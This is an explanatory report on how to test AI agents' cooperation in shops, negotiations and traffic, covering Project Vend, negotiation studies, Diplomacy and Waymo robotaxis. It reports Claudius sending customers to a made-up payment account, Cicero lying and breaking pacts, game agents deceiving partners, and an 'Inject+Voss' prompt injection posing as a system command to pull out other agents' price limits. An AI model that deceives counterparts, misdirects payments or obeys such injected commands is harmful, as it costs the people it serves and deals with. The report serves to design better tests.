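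### One shopkeeper and many customers

In Project Deal and Project Swap, agents dealt with other agents, while in Project Vend a single agent dealt with a whole office of people. Anthropic and Andon Labs had a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. The shop began as a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment.

In the first phase, in 2025, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack. Anthropic kept much of the rest artificial. Claudius's email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs staff secretly acted as its wholesaler and restocked the shelves. But the customers were real, and Claudius lost real money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it said only that it would keep the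 request in mind. It gave employees a 25% discount although they were nearly all of its customers. It agreed that this made little sense, but was offering discounts again within days.

For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to an account it had made up, which could have cost them money. A spending cap does not prevent this kind of loss, because it limits only what the agent pays out. A tester can prevent it by having the checkout, rather than the agent, supply the payment details.

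The second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and better tools, such as a record of what each item had cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the business did much better, expanding to New York and London and having few loss-making weeks towards the end. One of the most effective changes was to make Claudius check prices and delivery times before it answered a request. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, "Seymour Cash", to keep Claudius disciplined. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and refunds tripled. Cash was not an independent check, because it ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

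Better models were only one possible cause of the improvement. The tools, instructions and procedures had also changed, and employees had begun to tire of asking for discounts. Project Deal could isolate the effect of the model because it assigned models at random, but Vend had no comparable control. Vend's strength was producing situations that nobody would have thought to simulate. For example, Claudius and Cash were ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When another employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

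Anthropic then handed the shop to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, because its own staff had largely stopped trying to trick it. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) summarises the newspaper's account. Nearly 70 journalists joined the shop's Slack channel and twice persuaded Claudius to cut every price to zero, first by appealing to its "communist roots" and then by showing it forged notes of a board meeting that suspended its AI supervisor's authority. Claudius also approved buying a PlayStation 5, some wine and a live fish, gave them all away, and ended more than $1,000 in debt.

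A shopkeeper agent that gives away a PlayStation is transferring its principal's money to a customer, not creating a joint gain. A tester who measured only customer satisfaction would still have rated the newsroom shop very highly. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's problems came from its training to be helpful. If so, the same training can make an agent seem cooperative in a friendly trial and leave it easy to exploit in a hostile one.

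Months of trading with colleagues had not prepared the shop for a determined group of strangers in a newsroom, even though both groups were about equally playful and neither was trying to make a living from fraud. The newsroom test does not show how often ordinary customers would behave as the journalists did, because the journalists knew they were testing an AI system and would get a better story if the shop failed.

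### Who takes part, which runs are real and when humans step in

To go beyond these trials, a tester could start by recruiting people who do not work together. Each person should be randomly assigned an agent from one of several developers, because copies of one model may cooperate better with each other than with a rival's agent. Some participants should also have a reason to cheat. The tester could tell everyone that a few traders will be dishonest, and pay those few for whatever they extract. The tester would then have to compare whole markets with and without a cheat. Ten markets of 20 people with $100 each would put $20,000 at stake, plus the goods, so it makes sense to find the most effective tricks in simulation first.

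Tests with larger sums are harder to run safely. The organiser could let a few volunteers each offer one valuable item, such as a good bicycle, with a minimum price that the software enforces. That would show whether people brief their agents more carefully when they have more to lose, and the minimum price would stop an agent from selling the bicycle for $10.

Anthropic's parallel runs are worth copying, though the tester could draw the real run by lot after all of them have finished, having told participants beforehand that any run might count. This would let some people experience the consequences of having a weaker agent, while exposing the group to the losses of only one market. It would be unfair to those people, but the price differences in Project Deal suggest that compensating them would cost only a few dollars per deal. Conditions too harmful to compensate for, such as a market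 with no protection against fraud, should stay out of the draw.

The designer also has to decide when principals may overrule their agents. Project Deal allowed no intervention, though Anthropic says it does not think people should deploy agents this way. An approval step before each deal would have prevented the purchase of the second snowboard, but it could hide how often agents make such mistakes. A better arrangement is to let the agents finish trading, record every deal, and then give each principal a day to reject any of their own deals before the goods change hands. In a market the size of Project Deal, each person would have five or six deals to review. The tester would learn what the agents did on their own and how many of their deals people rejected.

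If an agent agrees to an illegal contract or tells customers to pay into an unknown bank account, someone has to stop it immediately. Before trading starts, the designer should write down which events justify stopping an agent and who has the authority to do it. The results should include the interrupted markets, marked as interrupted, because leaving them out would remove the worst failures from the record.

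## Testing in negotiation

In a negotiation, particular parties have to agree with one another, often about several terms at once, and if they fail they lose whatever a deal would have given them. Communication and commitment therefore matter more than in an open market with posted prices, where an agent that dislikes one offer can look for another. Negotiation is also easy to simulate, since a scenario needs little more than a page of instructions for each side.

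### Price and the rest of the deal

Suppose a seller will accept $40 or more for a desk and a buyer will pay $60 or less. The price divides a surplus of $20 between them. The buyer would also pay another $15 to have the desk delivered this week, which would cost the seller $5, so including delivery raises the surplus to $30. At a price of $60 with delivery, each side gains $15, compared with $10 each if the desk is sold alone for $50. Even polite agents achieve only two thirds of the possible surplus if they haggle over the price and never mention delivery.

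To find this trade, one of the agents has to reveal something about its principal. A buyer's agent helps both sides if it says that speed matters to its principal, but it mostly helps the seller if it says that its principal would pay $60 for the desk alone. A test should therefore record what an agent disclosed as well as how much it disclosed.

Even good agents will miss some worthwhile deals when they bargain with private information, so a test should not require them to close 100%. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) cite a theorem Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983. When each side's price limit is private, no set of rules can in general guarantee every worthwhile trade if the parties act in their own interests, can refuse a loss and receive no outside subsidy. For example, a buyer who would pay up to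 $60 has a reason to offer less, and will sometimes offer too little to close a worthwhile deal.

### The Yale study

Bergemann and colleagues had five models from 2025 haggle over single items. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, which makes 25 pairings. Every pairing negotiated over the same 600 listings from Craigslist and Amazon, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. Each agent knew only its own price limit. For 400 of the listings, a deal could benefit both sides. For the other 200, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so the agents should have walked away.

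The seller posted a price, the buyer replied, and they had up to ten rounds. Agents could write whatever they liked in messages, but only a separate "make offer" command counted as an offer. In negotiation tests, it is often unclear whether a message like "could you live with 50?" is an offer or only a question. The separate command removes this ambiguity, so software can score every negotiation without a person or another model interpreting the conversation.

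The table shows the average share of the surplus that each model took when it reached a mutually beneficial deal, and how often it sold below its own minimum when no good deal was possible.

| | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Sales at a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o3** | 47.2% | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 44.9% | 72.6% | 0.7% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 35.1% | 49.6% | 0.6% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 34.1% | 57.7% | 2.3% |
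| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 24.3% | 57.6% | 1.9% |

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum price, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then made large concessions and still closed 95.6% of the possible deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, yet it had the smallest share and the lowest rate of agreement, 86.4%. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that being accommodating does not even lead to more deals. That conclusion rests largely on Gemini 2.5 Flash's results as a buyer, and the model did reasonably well as a seller.

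For a test of cooperation, the rate of agreement matters more than the shares. The price only divides the surplus, so o3's 77% share came at the buyer's expense. The study's overall ranking multiplies share by rate of agreement, so it measures how well a model serves its own principal.

The losses in the last column are averages over five opponents, so they don't show which opponents a model lost to. GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 23 of the 200 impossible cases (11.5%) when o3 was the buyer. Its average over all 1,000 impossible cases was 2.3%, which is also 23 sales, so it never sold at a loss to anyone else. The same calculation shows that Gemini 2.5 Flash also sold at a loss only to o3. A tester could have run 800 negotiations with the other four buyers and declared GPT-4.1 safe, whereas 40 with o3 would have had about a 99% chance of exposing the weakness.

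Two features of the design limit how far these figures apply to ordinary use. Every agent's instructions included expert bargaining advice and required it to check each price against its limit, so agents with less guidance may make more bad deals. Delay also carried no penalty within the ten rounds, which favours patient hagglers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of simulated supply chains, does penalise delay. Its main experiment combines two types of buyer, two choices of who opens and four levels of patience, and runs each of the 16 combinations 15 times with each of nine models, for a total of 2,160 negotiations. If each round of delay shrinks the value of a deal by a tenth, a surplus of $20 is worth $16.20 by the third round, so an agent that holds out for a better price can leave both sides worse off.

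Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small Qwen3 models to negotiate. The models first learned to imitate another model's negotiations, and the smaller one's rate of selling at a loss to o3-mini fell from 4% to 0.25%. The researchers then trained it by trial and error, with a reward that gave no points for surplus whether the model walked away or accepted a loss, and the rate rose to 6.5%. Using a test score like this as a training reward can be risky because it doesn't distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad deal.

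### Warmth and dominance

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun et al., 2025) reports on a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The 451 agents took part in 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, they haggled over the price of a chair and negotiated rental and employment contracts. The contracts covered several issues, so agents could gain by trading concessions on one issue for concessions on another.

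Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 rate each set of instructions from 0 to 100 on warmth (friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs) and on dominance (assertiveness in pressing one's own). Over all negotiations, warmer agents gained more for themselves, created more joint value in the contract negotiations and left the other agent more satisfied. They did well because they reached more deals. In negotiations that ended in a deal, warmer agents earned fewer points from the contracts, and dominant agents earned more.

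An invented example shows how this can happen. If a warm agent takes $9 of a $20 surplus and reaches a deal in 95% of negotiations, it averages $8.55 per negotiation. A colder agent that takes $11 but reaches a deal in only 70% averages $7.70. The opposite can also happen. In negotiations over the price of the chair, dominant agents came out ahead even when failed negotiations were included. In either case, a tester who reports only the terms of completed deals will favour dominance.

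A friendly manner is different from a soft position on price, so the finding need not conflict with the accommodating buyer's poor results in the Yale study. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an entry called "Therapist 2.0", which was told to build rapport above all and then use what it learned to extract as much value as it could. It did well at both reaching deals and claiming value. An entry told to win by ruthless tactics did badly because other agents kept walking away.

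Warmth wasn't randomly assigned, so people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones. A tester could settle this by changing only the tone of one set of instructions. The satisfaction scores also came from AI agents, and their correlation of 0.576 with human ratings means they account for about a third of the variation in those ratings. Every negotiation was a single encounter, so the results don't show how a partner charmed into a poor contract would treat the warm agent in later negotiations.

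These agents' results also do not show how they would compare with people. *PieArena* (2026) collected 167 human negotiation sessions at a business school to make this comparison, and reports that leading agents reached the level of MBA students. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people and several language models played the same bargaining games. The two groups reached similar total surpluses, but the models traded more conservatively, a difference that the surplus alone would not have revealed.

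### Alliances that can break

A negotiation over the price of a desk ends with the sale, so it cannot test whether an agent keeps an agreement once breaking it becomes profitable. Researchers therefore also use games in which players form alliances and conquer territory.

In Diplomacy, seven players talk in private and then move their armies at the same time, and nothing enforces their promises. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) introduced Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with a planner that predicted other players' moves and looked for plans that suited both sides. Meta entered it anonymously in 40 games in an online league, where it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once. Anonymity made the test more realistic because opponents treated Cicero as a person, but it also meant that Cicero could mislead them about what it was. *AI Deception* (2023)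 reports that after a ten-minute outage, Cicero explained its absence in a way that implied it had a girlfriend. The survey also documents a promise Cicero never planned to keep and a non-aggression pact it broke.

Cicero's victories in Diplomacy are weaker evidence of cooperation than they first seemed. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen more games with people and found that Cicero won mainly through strategy, while its ability to persuade and deceive remained limited. Diplomacy rewards tactical skill so heavily that it is a poor test of how well an agent negotiates.

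*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts Risk into a game of the same name that reduces the tactics and leaves more to negotiation. Four players fight over 12 territories. Each has a secret objective to control two particular regions, and sees only the territories it holds or borders. Once per turn, a player can open a private conversation of up to eight messages. Players can also send troops to a rival, so keeping a promise of help can mean giving up troops. Agreements aren't binding, and the first player to reach its objective wins.

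Forty people from the researchers' university played 82 games, each against three AI agents. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with agents only. People won 41.5% of their games, compared with 22.0% for the average agent and 44.6% for the strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents agreed to deals in 94% of their negotiations. People did so less often, though O'Neill and colleagues give two different figures for them, 73.5% and 83.5%. People also rarely promised to send troops.

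The evidence is mixed for the paper's conclusion that people were less reliable partners than the agents. People kept 65.4% of their agreements and the average agent kept 70.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept 77.7%, differed from people by a statistically significant amount. Yet Gemini also sent deceptive messages in 31.2% of its negotiations, judging by its private reasoning, compared with 20.2% for the average agent. Because an agent can keep most of its agreements and still mislead its partners, a tester needs to measure deception as well as kept agreements.

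The researchers then changed the agents' instructions or options, using 162 starting positions.

| Change | Games won | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 22.2% | |
| **No negotiation** | 12.3% | |
| **One partner only** | 16.7% | Agreements kept rose from 70.6% to 77.0% |
| **Bargain harder** | 30.9% | Deals accepted without a counteroffer fell from 68.5% to 51.5% |
| **Seek more support** | 30.9% | Promises of troops received per deal nearly doubled |
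| **Deceive when necessary** | 32.7% | Negotiations with deception rose from 21.1% to 83.0% |

Negotiation clearly matters in this game, although the drop with a single partner may be chance. Deception had the highest win rate, so training agents to win would risk training them to lie. The game's design may also encourage some of this behaviour. Only one player can win, so every alliance has to end, and the agents' instructions call the action for opening a conversation "collude". Running the game again with a neutral label would take little effort.

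A longer game can reveal why an agent cooperated. In one game, Yellow allied with Blue on turn 3 while hiding that their objectives conflicted. Blue later betrayed Yellow, and Yellow pretended to forgive it. They renewed the alliance on turn 14, and on turn 17 Yellow betrayed Blue and won. If the test had stopped at turn 14, Yellow would have seemed a patient and forgiving partner. But a supplier and a retailer can both prosper for years, so the test should also include a version with several possible winners and no announced end.

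### Negotiating with suppliers

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI negotiators to make binding deals with suppliers at scale, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). The article adds that rules on how much authority the agents should have have not yet caught up with their use.

Published results come mostly from the companies themselves. Remko Van Hoek and colleagues reported in a 2022 *Harvard Business Review* article that Walmart, in a pilot of software from the company Pactum, reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers it approached, saved 1.5% on average and won longer payment terms. These figures come from Walmart, Pactum's customer, and cover only Walmart's gains. Humans negotiated for the suppliers.

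For example, suppose a buyer persuades a supplier to wait another 30 days for a $100,000 payment. If the buyer can borrow at 4% a year and the supplier at 12%, the buyer saves about $330 and the supplier loses about $990. The buyer's dashboard shows a saving, but the two companies together are about $660 worse off. Paying earlier in return for a small discount could have helped both. A tester needs to know the supplier's costs to tell these deals apart, and a real supplier has good reason to keep them private. The tester can know them in a simulation, or in a trial with suppliers who agree to reveal them to the tester alone.

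Principals usually restrict an agent's authority with spending caps, discount limits or a minimum gain. These limits can prevent good deals as well as bad ones. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) shows in theory how two agents with the same fairness rule can fail to trade. In the desk example, without delivery, suppose each agent must reject any deal that gives its principal less than half of the surplus it estimates. The buyer's agent knows that the desk is worth $60 to its principal, so it will pay at most $50. The seller's agent wrongly estimates the buyer's value at $80, so it will accept no less than $60. Proving that the seller's software follows the equal-split rule would not help, because the agents disagree about the buyer's value, not the rule.

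A simple price cap can block good deals and allow bad ones when a deal has several terms. A cap of $60 would block the desk with delivery at $62, even though that deal would leave the buyer $13 better off. It would allow a price of $58 for a desk that the buyer can't return if it arrives broken. A tester should check whether the software applies its limit to the value of the whole package, and include deals where the price alone is misleading.

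How hard an agent should press is a separate question. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* that Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side. People with less skilled agents can lose money even when nobody breaks a rule. Stanford HAI's *The art of the automated negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more in simulated retail negotiations. At that rate, a buyer would pay about $200,000 more on $10 million of supplies.

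### Leaking a principal's limits

"Inject+Voss", one of the best entries at claiming value in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, got other agents to reveal their limits through prompt injection (sending text that another agent mistakes for instructions). Its message looked like a system command. It asked for three offers, from the opening one to the "best and final", and assured the agent that the sender would not see the answer. If the agent later proposed anything worse than its final offer, Inject+Voss asked how it was supposed to accept that.

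A tester can easily check whether an agent leaks its limit. Software picks a buyer's limit at random, say $60 or $80, and shows it only to the buyer's agent. After the negotiation, a separate model reads the buyer's messages, with the offers removed, and guesses the limit. If it guesses right about half the time, the messages revealed nothing about the limit. If it is right 90 times in 100, the agent has been leaking the limit, even if it never stated the number. The tester should repeat this with a counterpart that tries the Inject+Voss trick, since an agent may withhold its limit from a polite counterpart but reveal it in response to a fake system command.

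The same method works with people's own belongings, but owners may overstate the lowest price they would accept. To encourage honesty, the tester can tell owners that, for a few items chosen by lot, they will draw a random price and buy the item at that price if it is at or above the stated minimum. An owner who would sell a lamp for $40 but claims to need $60 could then miss a sale at $50.

### Deception and broken promises

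The tester needs to know the truth to detect a lie, so the seller's instructions can say that the desk has a cracked leg in half of the runs and that all its legs are sound in the other half. The buyer's agent asks directly about the legs in every run, and software can compare the answer with the instructions. The desk is imaginary, so a false answer doesn't leave a real buyer with a broken one. The tester should count refusals to answer separately from false answers.

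The designer should decide before the test whether bluffs about limits count as lies, and should report them separately from lies about the goods. An agent that says "I can't go above $50" when its limit is $60 has said something false, but many human negotiators would consider this a normal part of bargaining.

An agent may not break a promise until later in a negotiation, so tests need to run long enough to catch it. The tester can save a long negotiation just after an agent makes a promise, then continue it in two copies. In one copy, the agent learns that it will deal with the same partner again. In the other, it learns that this is their last exchange. Both copies should give it the same chance to profit by breaking the promise. An agent that keeps its word only when it expects to deal with the partner again is responding to the threat of retaliation. That may be good enough for a supplier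 it deals with every month, but it offers little protection to a customer who buys only once.

### Binding a principal to a bad deal

Stanford HAI describes a negotiation in which a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone. The buyer's agent talked the seller down from the usual $1,000 but agreed to pay $900, which was $400 over the buyer's budget.

Impossible cases like those in the Yale study are an easy way to expose this, especially against the toughest available counterpart. Testers should also vary how the counterpart applies pressure, such as by announcing a deadline, offering a large discount from an inflated price or adding an attractive extra at the last moment. In a simulation, the agent can accept a ruinous offer and the software only records it.

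As in a market trial, real principals should be able to reject what their agents agreed to. An agent's acceptance should therefore produce only a draft agreement, which the tester scores before anyone reviews it. The other side has to know that the agreement is provisional, or a supplier might start production before it is final.

Requiring approval also changes the bargaining, because an agent may say its principal still has to agree and use this to seek another concession, as human negotiators do. To prevent this, the reviewer should be able to accept or reject the draft but not reopen it. Reviewers may also stop reading the drafts after a long run of good deals, so the tester should include a few fictitious drafts that break the principal's limits and count how many reviewers approve them.

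## Testing in traffic

Strangers on a busy road cooperate constantly, almost without words. Every driver wants to avoid a crash, but each would also like to go first, which makes traffic a mixed-motive setting. When Dafoe and colleagues used self-driving cars to illustrate cooperation in 2020, they were describing the near future. Alphabet's Waymo now runs driverless taxis, or robotaxis, in 15 American metropolitan areas. Traffic therefore provides a long record of automated agents dealing with the general public at speeds that can kill, which book swaps and simulated lakes can't.

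### A merge in numbers

Suppose car A is near the end of an on-ramp and car B is beside it on the freeway. A can merge or wait, and B can open a gap or hold its speed. The table shows how many seconds each driver loses, with A's loss first. A crash counts as a loss of 1,000 seconds for each driver.

| | B opens a gap | B holds its speed |
|---|---|---|
| **A merges** | 0, −2 | −1,000, −1,000 |
| **A waits** | −10, −2 | −10, 0 |

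If A merges into a gap, neither driver could do better by changing only their own choice. The same is true if A waits while B drives past. Merging is better for the pair because it delays them by 2 seconds in total rather than 10, but B bears the whole 2-second delay.

A must also predict what B will do. If B opens a gap with probability p, A loses an average of 1,000(1 − p) seconds by merging and 10 seconds by waiting, so it should merge only if p is above 99%. An automated car that is bad at predicting other drivers will therefore nearly always wait. This is safe, but drivers who learn that the car always waits have little reason to let it in. A tester who counts only crashes will still give the car a perfect score.

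Researchers often predict yielding from a driver's social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how much a person cares about others' outcomes relative to their own. *RACE-SM* (2024), a study of merging, credits Griesinger and colleagues with representing it as an angle on a ring. In the version that *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (2022) uses for cars, a driver tries to maximise

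R = r_self cos φ + r_other sin φ,

where r_self and r_other are the outcomes for the driver and for others. A driver with φ = 0° cares only about their own outcome, and one with φ = 90° only about the other's. At 45° the two weights are equal, which is how *Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario* (2023) defines a "prosocial" driver.

If A will merge only into a gap, B's score is −2 cos φ for opening one and −10 sin φ for holding its speed. B opens the gap if tan φ is above 0.2, which means φ is above about 11°, so even a slightly considerate driver should yield. But if the ramp is long and waiting would delay A by only 1 second, the threshold rises to 63°. A prosocial driver would then hold its speed because B would lose more time by slowing down than A would save, so a refusal to yield is not always a sign of selfishness.

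According to *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (2024), Schwarting and colleagues used human drivers' movements during merges and left turns to estimate how cooperative they were in a 2019 study. They then used predictions of what those drivers would do to plan an automated car's path. Such estimates can be ambiguous, because drivers also differ in their personal goals. A driver who doesn't slow down for another may not care about that person, or may just dislike braking. Watching the same driver on an empty road would help distinguish the two, since someone who dislikes braking will avoid it there too.

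The formula also needs to include everyone affected. If opening the gap delays B and the five cars behind it by 2 seconds each, the total delay is 12 seconds, while A saves only 10.

### From the simulator to the public road

Driving simulators let researchers test cars without anyone getting hurt in a crash. The simplest kind replays recorded traffic around the car under test, but the recorded drivers can't react to it. If the car slows down to let somebody in, the recorded car behind may drive through it. A test of merging therefore needs simulated drivers that respond. One way to build them is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that would explain people's recorded driving.

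The simulated drivers should also differ in altruism. *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021) points out that people vary widely in this respect, while research on automated cars often makes restrictive assumptions about it. A tester could populate a simulated freeway with drivers whose social value orientations are 0°, 20° and 45° and see whether the car still merges safely. As in Melting Pot, the designer should keep some of these drivers hidden from developers. *RACE-SM* builds social value orientation into the reward of a car that learns to merge by trial and error. If the other drivers in the test follow the same formula, the car may have learned to handle only drivers who follow it.

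On a closed track, testers can use a real car without putting the public at risk. *A Decentralized Time- and Energy-Optimal Control Framework for Connected Automated Vehicles* (2019) reports a test at Mcity, a track at the University of Michigan. Software planned an Audi A3's speed along a route that included an on-ramp and a roundabout. The car went 20% further on the same energy and finished the route in 17% less time than when a human drove it. These gains came from smoother driving, with less stopping at bottlenecks. The results don't show how the car would deal with an impatient driver who wants the same gap. *I-24 MOTION* (2023) notes that closed courses have this limit because they lack the ordinary drivers found on public roads.

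A compromise is to drive a real car on a test ground while it responds to simulated traffic, as in *Energy and Flow Effects of Optimal Automated Driving in Mixed Traffic* (Ard, Guo and colleagues, 2020). The car's physical behaviour is real, and if it misjudges a merge, it hits only a simulated vehicle. However, the other drivers are only as realistic as the software that controls them.

California's permit rules set out what a company must do before it moves on to public roads. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalised the current version in April 2026. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes three steps, and the table also includes the work that comes before them. The distances shown are for most ordinary cars; heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each step.

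| Stage | What the company needs first | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulator and closed track** | No road-testing permit | Staff at most |
| **Testing with a safety driver** | Tests in controlled conditions, a safety case, and proof that it can pay $5 million in damages | The safety driver and other road users |
| **Testing without a driver** | 50,000 miles with a safety driver, a record of failures, collisions and hard braking, and written notice to local authorities | Other road users |
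| **Public service** | Another 50,000 miles, without a driver | Paying passengers and other road users |

A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. According to California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the controlled tests must simulate "as closely as practicable" the conditions in which the car will operate. Members of the public may ride in a test car, but the company can't charge them. Robotaxi companies must meet separate requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

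The mileage requirement is weak evidence of safety. Sidley cites research that a company would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over 270 million miles, a reduction of 82%, which implies that humans would have about 3.8 such crashes per million miles. At that rate, an average human driver would complete 50,000 miles without one about 83% of the time, and a driver with twice the crash rate would do so about 68% of the time.

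The miles are more useful for exposing a car to situations nobody planned. The records companies must keep can capture some failures of cooperation, such as hard braking and "immobilizations", in which a driverless car stops in a live lane and a human has to move it. To measure cooperation properly, a tester would also need to know how often the car lets others in and how long it makes them wait.

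### Smoothing out traffic jams

Some traffic jams form without an accident or bottleneck. One driver brakes slightly, the next brakes a little harder, and cars further back come to a halt. This creates a stop-and-go wave that travels backwards through the traffic. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), a survey, links these waves to differences in how people drive and says that the waves increase braking and fuel use.

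In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), researchers put 22 vehicles on a ring-shaped track and asked the drivers to drive safely and close any widening gap to the vehicle ahead. One vehicle could control its own speed, but a trained driver always steered it. Controlling the speed of this one vehicle, less than 5% of the traffic, was enough to damp the stop-and-go wave. In some tests the trained driver also controlled the speed, so the method does not depend on a sophisticated agent.

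A car that smooths traffic has to leave a gap in front of it that other drivers would close, and the drivers behind it benefit without doing anything in return. The most obvious way to exploit the cooperative car is to change lanes into the gap, which drivers can do on a freeway but could not do in the ring experiment.

The CIRCLES project tested the idea on an open road in 2022, with 100 vehicles on Interstate 24 in Nashville. The survey called it the largest experiment of its kind on an open highway at the time. Adaptive cruise control normally adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle in front. The project added estimates of the traffic further down the road, so that cars could slow down before reaching a jam. The project's overall goal was to make freeway traffic at least 10% more energy-efficient.

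This extra realism made the result harder to measure. On the ring, devices in the vehicles recorded each vehicle's fuel use. On the freeway, cameras recorded how vehicles moved, and researchers had to use models to calculate their energy use. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) acknowledges that the evaluation relies heavily on those models and checks them by running real vehicles on rollers. A freeway also has different drivers every morning, so researchers can't repeat the same rush hour without the 100 cars to see what difference they made.

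Both trials are now more useful as examples of test design than as evidence about current technology. Research on the problem continues. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026), for instance, grew out of field experiments in autumn 2025.

### Crashes and right of way

Robotaxis provide much more data than either trial. Besides the 82% reduction in injury-causing crashes, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, which is 55 fewer than human drivers would have had. That implies about 58 crashes for humans and three for Waymo. With so few crashes, Waymo may have been lucky, but even nine would have been a reduction of 84%.

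Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general. The reductions were still 86% and 90% against newer human-driven cars with modern driver assistance, so the advantage does not come mainly from comparing new robotaxis with old cars.

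The evidence most relevant to cooperation comes from a 2025 study of 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's cars, which divided crashes into eleven types. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, where drivers have to settle who goes first. This shows that Waymo's cars handle such encounters safely, but not necessarily that they share the road well. A car can avoid many intersection crashes by giving way to everyone, but this delays the people behind it, and crash records don't include that delay.

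These results also cover a limited range of companies and roads. Only operators that publish their mileage can be compared this way, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

Freeways turned out to be harder. In November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get past a "traffic break", in which police officers hold back the traffic behind them. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that Waymo had already taken corrective action after similar incidents in May. On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo says the construction-site incidents involved no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard"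 warning*).

The DMV could act without waiting for an injury because its rules allow immediate restrictions if there is a substantial likelihood that somebody will be severely hurt before an investigation can finish. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the ban applies to Waymo's permits for public service and driverless testing. Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. The DMV has in effect sent Waymo back to the first permit stage on freeways, while the company's city service continues. To resume driverless operation on freeways, Waymo has to show that it has fixed the problem.

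The three cars at Burlingame also illustrate a risk of running many copies of one agent. If three unrelated drivers each had a 1% chance of misreading the closure, all three would misread it one time in a million. If three cars run the same software and encounter the same cones, the chance that all three misread it could be close to 1%.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut that at one point affected 130,000 customers turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

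Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights on the day of the power cut. But the cars sometimes send requests for remote employees to confirm their choices. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the power cut caused a sudden increase in these requests. Employees fell behind, and the delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

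An example with invented numbers shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose remote staff can answer 60 requests a minute, and each moving car sends one every ten minutes. A fleet of 500 cars sends 50 a minute, so hardly any car has to wait, and a test with that fleet would reveal no problem. A fleet of 800 sends 80 a minute, so a queue grows until about 200 cars are standing still and the other 600 send only as many requests as the staff can answer.

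The employees' attention is a shared resource, like the fish in GovSim's lake. Each request makes sense for the car that sends it but delays every other car in the queue. Unlike the fishing agents, these cars all have the same principal, so selfishness isn't the cause. They failed to coordinate, which caused problems for other road users.

Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent. Smith also suggests other causes, including a loss of wireless communication and poor systems for deciding which requests to answer first. Waymo's account supports the explanation that requests exceeded the staff's capacity, but it doesn't rule out the others.

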